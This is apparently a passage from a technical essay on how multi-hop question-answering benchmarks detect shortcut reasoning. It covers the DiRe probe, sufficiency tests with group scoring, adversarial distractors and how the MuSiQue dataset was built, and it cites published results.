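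This is expected because the model rates each paragraph without reference to the others, so deleting one does not affect the ratings of the rest. A and B do not overlap, so every paragraph remains in at least one of the two contexts. The paragraph that ranked highest in the full context still ranks highest wherever it is present, and if the combination rule uses the same ratings, the rule will return the same answer as the full context did.

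The check therefore guards only against missing disconnected reasoning in a model that reasons no other way. Researchers would need a model known to combine facts to measure the opposite error, where such a model still scores well on the probe.

Trivedi and colleagues describe the dataset score of 59.8 as an upper estimate of what disconnected reasoning can achieve on HotpotQA, but their own single-paragraph model scored 67.4. Training the ordinary XLNet on the probe evidently did not teach it every available shortcut, so 59.8 is better treated as the least that disconnected reasoning can achieve.

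The ordinary XLNet model had a DiRe score of 54.4, which is 13 points below that of the single-paragraph model, which makes no connections between paragraphs. We can't tell from the scores alone whether XLNet used both paragraphs on many questions that one paragraph could answer, or whether its shortcuts worked less well in the probe's unfamiliar contexts.

### Does the model do the same with the full context?

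A right answer on the probe shows that a model can produce the output from separate parts of the context, but not that it did so when it had the whole context. For example, a model might use the year 1947 to select India when it has both sentences, but choose the only country with a date when the Cold War sentence is missing. It would meet the DiRe condition even though it had connected the facts on the original question. Trivedi and colleagues express a similar reservation about the sufficiency test in the same paper, which requires a model to recognize incomplete contexts. A model may not treat part of a context the way it treats the whole.

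The same problem would arise with human readers. In the study by Min and colleagues, readers without the first gold paragraph scored about 82 F1, only five points below readers with the full context. If those readers took the DiRe probe, they would usually be more confident when they had the paragraph with the answer, so their combined score might be close to 82. That could leave as few as five points attributable to combining facts, even if the readers with all ten paragraphs had carefully used both gold ones. The remainder would be small because the questions were easy to answer from one paragraph, regardless of how the readers actually answered them.

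Lucky guesses also raise the DiRe score. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu, 2023) puts the share of comparison questions in HotpotQA at 20%. On the probe, a perfect model that always needed both paragraphs would have to guess between two answers for most of these and would be right about half the time, so these questions alone could give it a DiRe score of around 10 points. Zero is therefore not a realistic target, although 10 points is still far below XLNet's 54.4.

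The 17.5 points are stronger evidence than the 54.4. On the questions behind the 17.5, XLNet did better when it saw the two facts together than when its results from separate contexts were combined. This suggests that having both facts mattered, although some of the loss may be due to the unfamiliar contexts. XLNet could have scored the 54.4 points entirely through shortcuts, entirely by connecting the facts, or through any mixture of the two. They show that HotpotQA scores could establish little about combining facts, but not that XLNet rarely combined them.

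A model can also get a low DiRe score by connecting paragraphs in a way that doesn't help answer the question. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model could select two paragraphs because one names the subject of the other, without using the question. Taking out either paragraph removes that clue, so the model would do badly on the probe and seem to have reasoned jointly. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that disconnected reasoning is only one way of failing to combine information meaningfully.

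Training can also lower the score without a clear change in reasoning. Guo and colleagues treat a model's output as the sum of the effects of one paragraph, the remaining paragraphs, and all of them together. During training, they add the model's output for the full context to its outputs for two altered contexts. One replaces the remaining paragraphs with paragraphs from other questions, and the other changes 15% of the words or word pieces in the single paragraph. They intend the altered contexts to account for the shortcuts, so that the model learns joint reasoning from the full context.

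For BERT, this lowered the probe F1 for supporting sentences from 64.1 to 54.6, while the full-context score fell only from 83.8 to 82.8. The probe F1 for answers fell less, from 47.5 to 45.5, and for DFGN it rose from 44.5 to 48.3. Guo and colleagues interpret the overall reduction as an improvement in true multi-hop reasoning. They may be right, but their training also exposed the models to damaged contexts, and a model could have learned to treat those differently while processing complete contexts much as before.

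The probe also penalizes a model that replaces a missing fact with memorized knowledge, a difficulty for deletion tests in general.

### Why longer chains are harder to compare

Counting the best division makes sense if the question is whether any disconnected route exists. But it also gives a model more chances to succeed as the number of supporting facts grows. Suppose that a model which needs all the facts has a 10% chance of producing the right output by luck on each division. If the divisions were independent, its chance of at least one success would be

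1 − (1 − 0.10)^n,

where n is the number of divisions. That is 10% for two facts, 27% for three and 52% for four. In reality the contexts overlap heavily, so the successes would tend to occur together and the increase would be smaller. Its size is hard to predict, but the best division can never score lower than one chosen in advance.

The meaning of a success also depends on the number of facts. With two facts, it shows that the model did not need to see them together. With four, the successful division may leave three of them together in one context. The DiRe score does not measure how many hops the model made, so a model that connects those three facts and skips only the last connection can get the same score as one that uses each fact separately.

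These problems affect comparisons between questions of different lengths, but not the HotpotQA results, because each HotpotQA question has only one division. If the DiRe score rises from two hops to four, longer questions might have more shortcuts, or the score might be higher only because it is the best of seven divisions instead of one. Reporting the average over all divisions alongside the best score would help distinguish these explanations, since the average does not rise merely because there are more divisions.

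### Models that return only text

To combine answers, the researcher needs confidence scores that are comparable across the two contexts. XLNet and the recurrent network provide usable scores because they rate the possible answer phrases in the text. A model that writes its answer word by word assigns a probability to each word or word piece, and a researcher with access to these can multiply them to get the probability of the whole answer. Multiplying favors short answers, so a long correct name found through a shortcut may score lower than a short wrong answer.

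Ramesh and colleagues used DiRe scores to evaluate models based on T5, a language model that generates text. These models write out a reasoning path before the answer, naming the paragraphs and sentences they use. This makes the supporting-fact half of the probe simple, because combining two lists doesn't require confidence scores. Their own model, SeqGraph, also uses links from the entities in one paragraph to the paragraphs about those entities. They report that SeqGraph reduced disconnected reasoning, as measured by the DiRe score, and improved answers on the original questions.

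They also use "disconnected reasoning" more loosely, for outputs with the right answer but the wrong paragraphs or facts in the reasoning path. This is easy to check when a model writes out its path, but it is not the DiRe condition. The shortcut model in the India example returns the right answer and exactly the right facts, so comparing its path with F_s would reveal no error.

Many current language models are available only through services that may return text without probabilities. A researcher can still bound the probe score. For a given division, the combination rule always keeps one of the two answers, so the result must lie between the lower and the higher of their scores. When both answers are right or both are wrong, the confidence scores don't affect whether the combined answer is right, so only the cases with one right answer are uncertain. Some of these are easy to settle. For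 example, if a model answers "India" in one context and declines to answer in the other, treating the refusal as zero confidence leaves "India" as the combined answer.

For the remaining cases, the researcher needs a substitute for confidence, and *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tests one that requires only text. The model answers the same multi-hop question under three prompting methods, one direct and two that break the question into steps in different ways. Disagreement between the answers was a good indicator of error, even for frontier models whose accuracy improved little with the extra steps. The proposed explanation is that a model's factual knowledge is stable, while invented answers vary between attempts.

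A DiRe probe could use the same idea by asking each question in several ways with each reduced context and keeping the answer with more agreement. But the experiments were closed-book, so they do not show that agreement is a good measure when the model has some of the evidence. A model might answer "France" every time only because France is the only country left in the text. Three prompts also allow few levels of agreement, so many answers would tie.

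In their 2026 audit, Tao and colleagues remove the evidence for one hop at a time and check only whether each new answer is correct, which avoids the comparison.

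## How do sufficiency tests with group scoring work?

A researcher can also ask the model whether the context is sufficient to answer the question, instead of comparing confidence scores. The shortcut model in the India example wrongly answers yes when the date of the Cold War is missing. Trivedi and colleagues used this idea in the contrastive support sufficiency test, which they introduced in the same 2020 paper as the DiRe probe. For each question, the model receives several versions of the context, only one of them sufficient, and it gets credit only if it classifies every version correctly.

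### Unanswerable questions and contrast sets

The test combines two existing ideas, the first of which is the use of unanswerable questions. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 of these to the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, creating SQuAD 2.0. Crowd workers made each question relevant to its paragraph and made sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph about American conservation law mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but a model may give the name of the Act.

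SQuAD 2.0 scores each question separately. On an unanswerable question, a model gets 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. A model that always abstains scores 48.9 F1 on the test set, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable. The best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3, which is closer to 48.9 than to the human score of 89.5.

The idea of scoring related examples together comes from contrast sets. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples, usually so that the correct answer changed. For example, if a question asked which of two battles came first, an expert could swap their dates in the passage. A model passes a contrast set only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly. On DROP, a dataset of questions that often involve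 counting or arithmetic, one strong model scored 79.9 F1 on the original test and 54.2 on the edited examples, but passed only 39.0% of the sets. On four other datasets, people scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals, so the edits had not made the tasks much harder for a careful reader.

Gardner and colleagues advised against producing such edits automatically, because a program usually can't detect that an edit has changed the answer unless it can already do the task. Multi-hop datasets avoid this problem because their annotations identify the supporting facts. A program can delete one of these facts and change the label from "sufficient" to "insufficient" even if it can't do the task. The new label is correct as long as no other paragraph repeats the deleted information.

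Constructing unanswerable examples automatically may still make a test easier. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried two automatic methods. Their best model scored 83.0 and 89.6 F1 on data with these examples, compared with 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, where people wrote the unanswerable examples.

### Building the versions

For a question with two supporting facts, Trivedi and colleagues make three versions of the context. Two versions each omit one supporting fact, and the third keeps both but omits a distractor. The table applies this to the toy question about the Cold War.

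| Sentence removed | Correct label | Shortcut model | Connecting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 countries were involved in World War 2" (distractor) | Sufficient | Sufficient, "India" | Sufficient, "India" |
| "The cold war started in 1947" (f1) | Insufficient | Sufficient | Insufficient |
| "India got independence from UK in 1947" (f2) | Insufficient | Either | Insufficient |

The shortcut model fails on the version without f1 because it accepts the sentence about the 1950 war in place of f1. On the version without f2, its judgment depends on whether it accepts the undated sentence about France, but it gets no credit either way because it has already failed the version without f1.

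The sufficient version must omit a distractor so that its length does not reveal the label. If it kept all five sentences of the toy context while the other versions had four, a model could label every context correctly by counting sentences. On HotpotQA, which has ten paragraphs per question, all three versions have nine.

With k supporting facts, there are 2^k − 2 ways to remove some of them but not all. Adding the sufficient version gives

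2^k − 1 versions,

or 3 for two facts, 7 for three and 15 for four. To keep the lengths equal, Trivedi and colleagues remove exactly k − 1 paragraphs from every version, making up the number with distractors where necessary. The Billy Giles question, for example, has three supporting paragraphs, and contexts in MuSiQue have 20 paragraphs, so each version would have 18.

| Supporting paragraphs missing | Number of versions | Distractors also removed |
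|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |

Giving every context the same number of paragraphs removes only the most obvious cue that a hop was deleted. *ChainCheck* (2026) reports that simple surface features can still identify most of the contexts missing one.

### One score for the whole group

For each version, the model classifies the context as sufficient or insufficient. For the sufficient one, it also gives an answer. If s is its answer score on the sufficient version, then

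group score = s if all 2^k − 1 labels are right, and 0 otherwise.

The same rule works for supporting facts, with s as the score for identifying them.

A model that labels every context "sufficient" scores 0 on every question because it mislabels all the insufficient ones. A model that labels every context "insufficient" also scores 0, because it mislabels the sufficient version. If each label counted separately, the second model would get two out of three right on a question with two supporting facts, and 14 out of 15, or 93%, on a question with four.

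MuSiQue-Full pairs each question with two contexts, one sufficient and one insufficient. The insufficient context lacks the answer to one of the question's component questions. The model labels each context as sufficient or insufficient. If either label is wrong, the pair scores 0. Otherwise, it scores the answer F1 from the sufficient context. In the MuSiQue paper, Trivedi and colleagues call this score An+Sf, for answer and sufficiency.

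Two-hop and four-hop questions therefore have the same number of labels, which makes their scores easier to compare. But each pair tests only one gap, so a model could skip one hop of a four-hop question and still pass if the missing information belonged to a different hop.

Pair scoring is still in use. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 language models on pairs of contexts, including 1,000 pairs based on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They did not ask the models for a separate sufficiency label. Under their strict measure, a model passes a pair only if it answers correctly with the sufficient context and says it does not know with the insufficient one.

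*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) arranges four contexts in order. The first has no real support for the answer, the second has part of it, the third has just enough, and the fourth adds redundant or harmless text. "Flip accuracy" is the share of questions for which the model first favors answering over abstaining at the third context. One of the paper's models, trained only on sufficient contexts, favored answering at the third context every time, but it had also favored answering at the first two, so its flip accuracy was zero. The same model had the highest exact match and F1 of the four compared on ordinary answerable questions.

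This test needs four contexts, however many hops a question has. But it covers only one path from no evidence to sufficient evidence, while the test by Trivedi and colleagues includes every partial set of supporting facts.

### Larger groups are harder to pass

If a model labels each version correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all m labels in a group right with probability p^m. The table gives this probability for random guessing (p = 0.5) and for a model that is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95).

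| Group | Labels | Coin flip | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue-Full pair | 2 | 1 in 4 | 90% |
| Two supporting facts | 3 | 1 in 8 | 86% |
| Three supporting facts | 7 | 1 in 128 | 70% |
| Four supporting facts | 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 46% |

A model that gets 95% of labels right therefore passes 86% of groups with two supporting facts but only 46% of groups with four. To pass 86% of the larger groups, it would need to get about 99% of labels right. Group scores can fall from two hops to four even when label accuracy stays the same, so the drop is not evidence that the model reasons worse over longer chains. HotpotQA avoids this problem because all its questions have two supporting paragraphs.

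When most versions in a group are insufficient, random guessing passes more often if it matches the proportion of sufficient versions than if it follows a fair coin. A model that randomly predicts "sufficient" one time in three passes a group of three with probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 15%, compared with 12.5% for a fair coin. For groups of fifteen, predicting "sufficient" one time in fifteen gives a pass rate of about 2.5%, compared with 1 in 32,768 for a fair coin. A model could learn these proportions from its training data. When Trivedi and colleagues trained on the transformed HotpotQA, they dropped half of the insufficient contexts so that the two labels were equally common.

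Removing only one supporting fact at a time would keep groups smaller. A question with four facts would then have five versions instead of fifteen, and a model with 95% label accuracy would pass 77% of groups. A model that correctly labels every version with one fact missing will usually also be correct when two or three are missing, so the extra versions may add more opportunities for error than information.

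### Errors are rarely independent

The figures above are only a guide, because errors on related versions tend to occur together or to exclude each other. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out how far this can change the result for pairs. If a model gives a correct responses to n pairs, out of a possible 2n, the number of pairs it passes must lie between

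max(0, a − n) and ⌊a/2⌋,

where the second expression is half of a, rounded down. With 100 pairs and 150 correct responses, that means between 50 and 75 pairs. Independent errors would give about 56.

To judge where a model falls within this range, Johnson and Marasović count the ways in which its correct responses could be spread over the pairs. The number of arrangements in which it passes exactly c pairs is

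C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The first factor chooses the pairs that pass, the second chooses the pairs with exactly one correct response, and the third chooses which response in each of these is the correct one. With two pairs and two correct responses, there are 2 arrangements in which one pair passes and 4 in which neither does. A model's "relative consistency" is the share of all arrangements that pass no more pairs than it did.

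They applied this to some of the contrast sets by Gardner and colleagues. In one, a parser (a program that analyzes a sentence's grammar) had to decide which earlier word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" describes the demanding, while in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". The parser's accuracy was 55.3%, but it passed only 17.3% of the pairs, fewer than the 25% expected from coin flips between two options. Its relative consistency was close to zero. On another dataset, a reading-comprehension model passed almost the same share of pairs, 17.6%, with an accuracy of only 40.1%, but its relative consistency was 97.8%.

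The parser tended to make the same choice in both sentences, which guarantees an error in one of them. A model that is strongly biased toward calling contexts sufficient will fail sufficiency pairs in the same way. Relative consistency can help detect this, but a high value is harder to interpret because the calculation treats all examples as equally difficult. If some pairs are easier than others, a model's correct responses will be concentrated in those pairs even if it is not especially sensitive to the change in the text.

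Zhang and colleagues report scores for sufficient and insufficient contexts both separately and together, so the assumption of independence can be checked directly. On the multi-hop pairs, the Qwen3.5-9B model in its "thinking" mode answered 84.0% of questions correctly with the sufficient context and abstained on 67.8% with the insufficient one. Multiplying these rates predicts that it would pass 57.0% of pairs, and it passed 55.3%. All 39 models passed fewer pairs than this method predicts, by about one to six percentage points. Independence is therefore a good approximation here, but it slightly overestimates the pass rate, perhaps because a model that tends to answer does so with both contexts.

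In other tests, errors cluster in the same groups, so more groups pass than would if errors were independent. The main model that Sato and colleagues trained abstained on 93.4% of the insufficient contexts, of which each group has two, and favored answering on 83.3% of the minimally sufficient ones. Its flip accuracy was 0.81, compared with the 0.73 expected if errors were independent.

The gap can be much wider for larger groups. Gardner and colleagues made 339 edited examples in 70 sets for BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, so a typical set had the original and about five edits. Their model scored 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on the edits. If errors were independent and the sets equal in size, it would have passed roughly 17% of the sets, but it passed 59.0%. The 46% in the table for groups of fifteen could therefore be far too low for a real model.

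A group score is easier to interpret alongside the separate accuracies on sufficient and insufficient contexts, because two models with the same group score may make opposite errors, one answering too often and the other abstaining too often.

### Does grouping alone lower the score?

A model can lose credit for a whole group by making one mistake, so its score might drop after the transformation even if the missing facts have no effect. To test this, Trivedi and colleagues made three nearly identical versions of each HotpotQA question, each with a different distractor removed from the context. All three contexts were sufficient, and XLNet had to give the right output for all of them to earn credit. Its exact-match scores were barely lower than on the original questions, but they fell by about 18% on the sufficiency groups, which also have three versions.

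The control rules out the simplest explanation, that requiring three successes always lowers the score substantially. A model that can answer a question will probably still answer it when an irrelevant paragraph is removed, so it tends to get all three near-copies right or all three wrong.

The control does not rule out labeling errors as another explanation. In the sufficiency groups, the correct label changes between versions, so the model has to make new decisions, which it can get wrong. If a model connects the facts perfectly but mislabels 5% of contexts at random, it will pass about 86% of the groups. An answer F1 of 71.9, XLNet's score on the original questions, would then fall to about 62 even though the model used no shortcut.

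Trivedi and colleagues argue that the fall shows that models rely on disconnected reasoning, because a model that really connected facts would detect insufficient contexts. That may explain some of the fall, but testing with near-copies cannot separate this cause from ordinary labeling errors. A closer control would use groups in which the correct label also changes but only one fact matters. For example, the model could judge whether the context answers a single-hop question, once with the relevant paragraph and twice without it. If it did well on these groups but badly on the multi-hop ones, its difficulty would more clearly come from combining facts.

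### A probe with a third label

The transformed dataset might have its own shortcuts. To measure them, Trivedi and colleagues designed a DiRe probe for the sufficiency test. A model could pass that test by detecting each fact separately, without connecting them. For example, it could label the context sufficient whenever it found both a sentence about the start of the Cold War and a sentence about a country with an independence date.

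The probe checks whether a model can do this, using contexts that never contain both supporting facts. A question with two supporting facts, f1 and f2, has three such contexts. As before, one distractor, f_r, makes the context lengths equal.

| Removed from the context | Support present | Label |
|---|---|---|
| f1 and f_r | Part of it | 0 |
| f2 and f_r | Part of it | 0 |
| f1 and f2 | None | −1 |

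The third label, −1, is necessary because without it "insufficient" would be correct for all three contexts, and a model could pass by always predicting it. To distinguish 0 from −1, the model has to detect each of f1 and f2 when the other is absent, and detect when both are absent. A model that can do this can also label the original sufficiency group without using one fact to interpret the other.

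The question scores 0 if any of the three labels is wrong. Otherwise, the two contexts with partial support go through the ordinary DiRe probe. If F_s has more than two facts, each way of dividing it produces its own set of three contexts, and the question gets the highest score from any division.

The labels 0 and −1 mean something different from the sufficiency labels the model learned on the transformed data, so the model has to be trained on the probe. The result is therefore a DiRe score for the dataset.

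### How much the transformation reduced shortcuts

XLNet's DiRe score for HotpotQA answers was 59.8 F1 on the original dataset and 40.7 on the transformed one. Scores on the other measures, which also cover supporting paragraphs and sentences, fell by 12 to 26 points.

The version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time fell from 67.4 to 44.1 answer F1. Because this model cannot compare paragraphs, Trivedi and colleagues had it judge separately whether each paragraph looks like a supporting one, and they counted the context as sufficient if it found more than one. This rule works fairly well because HotpotQA questions always have two supporting paragraphs, which are often recognizable individually.

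A score of 44.1 is still high for a model that doesn't connect information between paragraphs. It is also higher than XLNet's score of 40.7 on the probe. As with the original dataset, the probe score is therefore not an upper bound on what disconnected reasoning can achieve.

Part of the drop from 59.8 to 40.7 comes from the three extra labels. If the labels and answers were independent, a model that got all three labels right on 68% of questions would show the whole drop, and that takes only about 88% accuracy on each label. The extra labels make shortcuts less effective, since a model that can only guess the answer now gets less credit, but they also lower the scores of models that do connect facts. The transformed dataset is a better test of joint reasoning only if it lowers the scores of shortcut models more than those of other models.

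The MuSiQue results are clearer on this point. In the table, "answer only" is answer F1 on the answerable questions, and "pair score" is An+Sf on MuSiQue-Full.

| Model | Answer only | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Selects several paragraphs, then answers | 52.3 | 34.8 |
| Breaks the question into steps | 49.0 | 32.2 |
| Reads one paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Sees only the context | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Sees only the question | 4.6 | 0.0 |

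Under pair scoring, the best model kept about two thirds of its score, while the single-paragraph model, which could not combine paragraphs, lost nearly all of its score. The gap between them grew from 16.6 to 32.5 points, as it should in a test of joint reasoning.

The question-only model scored 0 because both members of a pair have the same question. The model gets the same input twice and gives the same label twice, so it always gets one of them wrong. The single-paragraph model often has a similar problem. It selects one paragraph and ignores the rest, so if it selects the same paragraph from both contexts, it can't tell the contexts apart.

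The single-paragraph scores of 44.1 on HotpotQA and 2.3 on MuSiQue are not directly comparable because the two models had different information. The HotpotQA model examined every paragraph and counted the promising ones, which gave it some information about the whole context. The MuSiQue model had no such count. A counting model might have scored more than 2.3, although MuSiQue's distractors are also harder to distinguish from supporting paragraphs.

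Wrong labels also limit pair scores. One of the MuSiQue researchers judged 50 contexts from MuSiQue-Full and agreed with the dataset's label for 45. If the other five labels are wrong and that rate is typical, up to 20% of pairs could contain an error, and a perfect reader would get no credit for those pairs.

### Missing facts or misleading ones?

Adversarial distractors target the same shortcuts by adding text to the context. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, examined 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA and found that 26 could be answered by matching the question's words to a single sentence. They then wrote a program that produces a competing sentence.

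One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. His biography names Tata Consultancy Services, and the company's paragraph gives the answer, Mumbai. No other paragraph mentions a headquarters, so a model can answer without reading the biography. The program copies the company's paragraph and changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi". It also replaces the company's name in the copy with "Valencia Street Circuit", a title from elsewhere in the dataset, so that the context doesn't support two answers. A model that looks only for a headquarters now has two candidates, while one that has read Warrier's biography can still choose the right one.

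The borrowed title would otherwise appear nowhere else in the context, so a model could learn to ignore any paragraph with an isolated title. Jiang and Bansal therefore also add the real paragraph with that title. Each new paragraph replaces an original distractor, so the number of paragraphs stays the same.

These contexts lowered a recurrent baseline's exact match from 42.32 to 26.67. Training on similar contexts raised it to 37.65, so the model could adapt to many of the new distractors, as single-paragraph BERT had in the study by Min and colleagues.

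Trivedi and colleagues compared the two methods using XLNet's DiRe score for the dataset, measured as a joint F1 for the answer and the supporting sentences.

| Version of HotpotQA | DiRe score, joint F1 |
|---|---|
| With adversarial distractors | 47 |
| With the sufficiency transformation | 36 |
| With both | 33 |

The difference between 47 and 36 overstates the advantage of the sufficiency transformation, because only the 36 depends on the three extra labels. The last two rows use the same scoring rule, so the three-point drop between them is a fairer estimate of what adversarial distractors add to the transformation.

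The small gain is plausible because the methods address different weaknesses. An adversarial distractor blocks a shortcut only if it offers a convincing alternative to the shortcut's answer. The sufficiency transformation does not require predicting the shortcut, but it leaves the original question and distractors unchanged, so a model can still answer the sufficient version without connecting the facts. When building MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing questions in which each hop depends on the one before.

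## Can questions be built so that no step can be skipped?

HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote each question from a pair of paragraphs, without testing whether a model would need both. Trivedi and colleagues instead built MuSiQue from existing single-hop questions, joining two of them only if a model struggled to answer the second without the answer to the first.

By the earlier calculation, a dataset favors working through all k hops only if r, the chance of getting the last hop right on its own, is below p^k. With p = 0.9, r must be below 0.81 for two hops, 0.73 for three and 0.66 for four. If the builders could get r down to 0.25, a model that worked through every hop could be up to 3.2 times as likely to answer two-hop questions correctly as one that skipped to the last hop, and up to 2.6 times as likely for four-hop questions.

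### The MuSiQue condition

Every MuSiQue question has a graph of sub-questions q_1 to q_n with answers a_1 to a_n. An edge from q_j to q_i means that q_i mentions a_j, so it depends on a_j. The Billy Giles question is a chain of three sub-questions, from his place of death to the currency used there, but other graphs have branches. One question asks when the company that gave McDonaldization its name first opened in the country where Horndean is located. The company (McDonald's) and the country (England) can be found independently, and the last sub-question depends on both.

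Let M be a strong trained model and C the context, and let q_i[−a_j] be the sub-question q_i with the answer a_j masked. The question satisfies the MuSiQue condition if

M(q_i[−a_j], C) ≠ a_i for every edge from q_j to q_i, and

M(q_i, ∅) ≠ a_i for every sub-question q_i.

M must fail on a sub-question when it has the context but not the previous answer, and it must fail on every sub-question when it has no context. The first condition is meant to guard against surface cues and the second against memorized knowledge. In the Billy Giles example, M has to get "What is the unit of currency in ___?" wrong even with all the paragraphs available. If the context mentioned only one currency, M would probably get it right, and the question would not qualify.

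A question can satisfy the condition for one model M and violate it for another that detects cues better or has memorized more facts.

### Filtering the single-hop questions

The single-hop questions came from five datasets based on English Wikipedia, including SQuAD. Trivedi and colleagues removed questions that none of five trained models could answer even partly, since these were probably annotation errors. They then looked for pairs of questions with different supporting paragraphs in which the second question mentions the answer to the first. Three automatic checks tested whether the answer and its mention in the second question referred to the same entity. The checks seem to have worked well, because crowd workers later rejected only 8% of the pairs.

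The next step, disconnection filtering, applies the MuSiQue condition to each half of a pair. The model M was Longformer, a language model for long texts, and Trivedi and colleagues always tested it on questions that were not in its training data.

Two Longformer models were given the first question of each pair, called the head, without any context. The head was kept if their average answer F1 was below 0.5. For the second question, the tail, the first answer was masked and the models received the supporting paragraph along with nine distractors. The tail was kept if the average answer F1 was at most 0.25, or if it was at most 0.75 and the models had not identified the supporting paragraph perfectly.

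The filter kept 74.5% of heads but only 26.5% of tails. For nearly three quarters of the tail questions, the models could produce at least part of the answer without the information that was supposed to be necessary. Without such a filter, most links between chained single-hop questions are likely to be weak.

The filter is looser than the condition in two respects. First, a tail can pass even if the models often answered it correctly, as long as they chose the wrong evidence. Second, only heads had to pass the test without context. In a chain of three, the middle question had to pass both tests because it is the tail of one pair and the head of the next, but the last question had to pass only the tail test. A model that knows Northern Ireland's currency can therefore still answer the Billy Giles question without the last paragraph.

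Trivedi and colleagues also estimated how much of the finished dataset satisfies the condition by repeating the filtering on the validation set, using models trained on the final training set. They found that 79.0% of tails and 87.7% of heads passed. These rates are far better than in the original pool, but a four-hop chain has three links. If the links failed independently, all three would hold in only about half of such chains.

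### Distractors and the training split

The surviving pairs were combined into graphs of two to four hops, and 17 crowd workers turned the graphs into natural questions. About 68% of the 24,814 questions have two hops and 8% have four.

To find distractors, Trivedi and colleagues searched with all the sub-questions of a chain at once, after deleting the intermediate answers. For Billy Giles, the search terms would include "currency" and "part of the UK" but not "Belfast". They searched only the supporting paragraphs of other single-hop questions, so a distractor for one question could be a supporting paragraph for another and would not be recognizable by its style. Given 20 paragraphs but not the question, a model identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from the whole of Wikipedia, and 0.0 when they came from the restricted pool.

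The same sub-questions, sub-question answers and supporting paragraphs recur throughout MuSiQue, which has only 4,132 distinct final answers. A model could exploit this by memorizing them from the training set. Trivedi and colleagues therefore made sure that no training question shares any of them with the validation or test set.

The table shows how answer F1 changes for three models when these precautions are left out one at a time. The first model sees the context without the question, the second sees the question with one paragraph, and the third sees the question with the full context.

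| Version of MuSiQue | Context only | One paragraph | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.4 | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Without disconnection filtering | 8.6 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| With a random training split | 69.5 | 85.1 | 87.3 |

With a random split, a model could score 69.5 without knowing the question, so overlap with the training set can make a multi-hop dataset almost worthless as a test of reasoning. The filter increased the advantage of reading the full context over reading one paragraph from only 1.4 points to 10.3 in the released version.

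The case for longer contexts is weaker. When Trivedi and colleagues went from 10 to 20 paragraphs with distractors from the restricted pool, the full-context model's score fell from 54.1 to 42.3, while the single-paragraph model's rose from 28.0 to 32.0. They concluded that 20 paragraphs make the dataset harder and less open to cheating. For these two models, the longer context made the dataset harder but cut the full-context model's lead from 26.1 points to 10.3.

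### The unanswerable twins

Each question in MuSiQue-Full has an unanswerable version. To create it, Trivedi and colleagues picked one sub-question at random and made sure that no paragraph in the context contained its answer. This is stricter than deleting only the annotated paragraph, because a distractor might repeat the missing fact, as the paragraph about Joe Diffie's song does in HotpotQA.

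But it can also make the gap easier to detect. If "Belfast" is the withheld answer, the context loses the paragraph about Giles's death and probably the one that places Belfast in Northern Ireland. A model can then detect the gap from the absence of either paragraph.

The randomly chosen sub-question is also the last one in half of the two-hop questions, a third of the three-hop ones and a quarter of the four-hop ones, or about 40% of the test set. The contexts of these twins lack the final answer. If the context has no other answer of the right type, a model can recognize such a twin without connecting any steps.

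In the hand check of MuSiQue-Full, the researcher disagreed with 5 of 50 labels. If 10% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, both labels are right in 0.9², or 81%, of pairs, so even a perfect reader could score only about 81. People scored 78.0 F1 on the answerable questions, so a realistic human pair score would be nearer 63. The best model's pair score of 34.8 looks less poor against 63 than against 100. With only 50 labels checked, however, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, and some of the five disagreements may have been the researcher's mistakes.

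### How far the construction succeeded

The models in the MuSiQue paper are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The best of them scored 49.8 F1 on the validation set, 28.2 points below the human score. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gap was only 3.4 points.

That model broke each question into sub-questions and answered them in order. Its F1 was 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. If we treat F1 as a success rate, 57.9 implies p of about 0.76 per hop, and p^k would then be 44 for three hops and 34 for four, which roughly matches the decline. Another model, which read the whole context and answered in one pass, stayed at around 42 regardless of the number of hops. We would expect a constant score from a model that skips to the last hop, although longer questions may also have had easier final steps.

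MuSiQue's DiRe score was 37.8 answer F1, compared with 68.8 for HotpotQA and 63.4 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. Trivedi and colleagues cite this as evidence that MuSiQue is harder to cheat on. It is harder in absolute terms, but the type of model they used for the probe also did worse on the ordinary questions, scoring 47.3 on MuSiQue and 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The DiRe score is about 80% of the ordinary score on both datasets. By this measure, MuSiQue's construction made shortcuts less successful but no less important relative to the model's overall performance. The 37.8 may be somewhat inflated, since longer questions give the probe more divisions to choose from.

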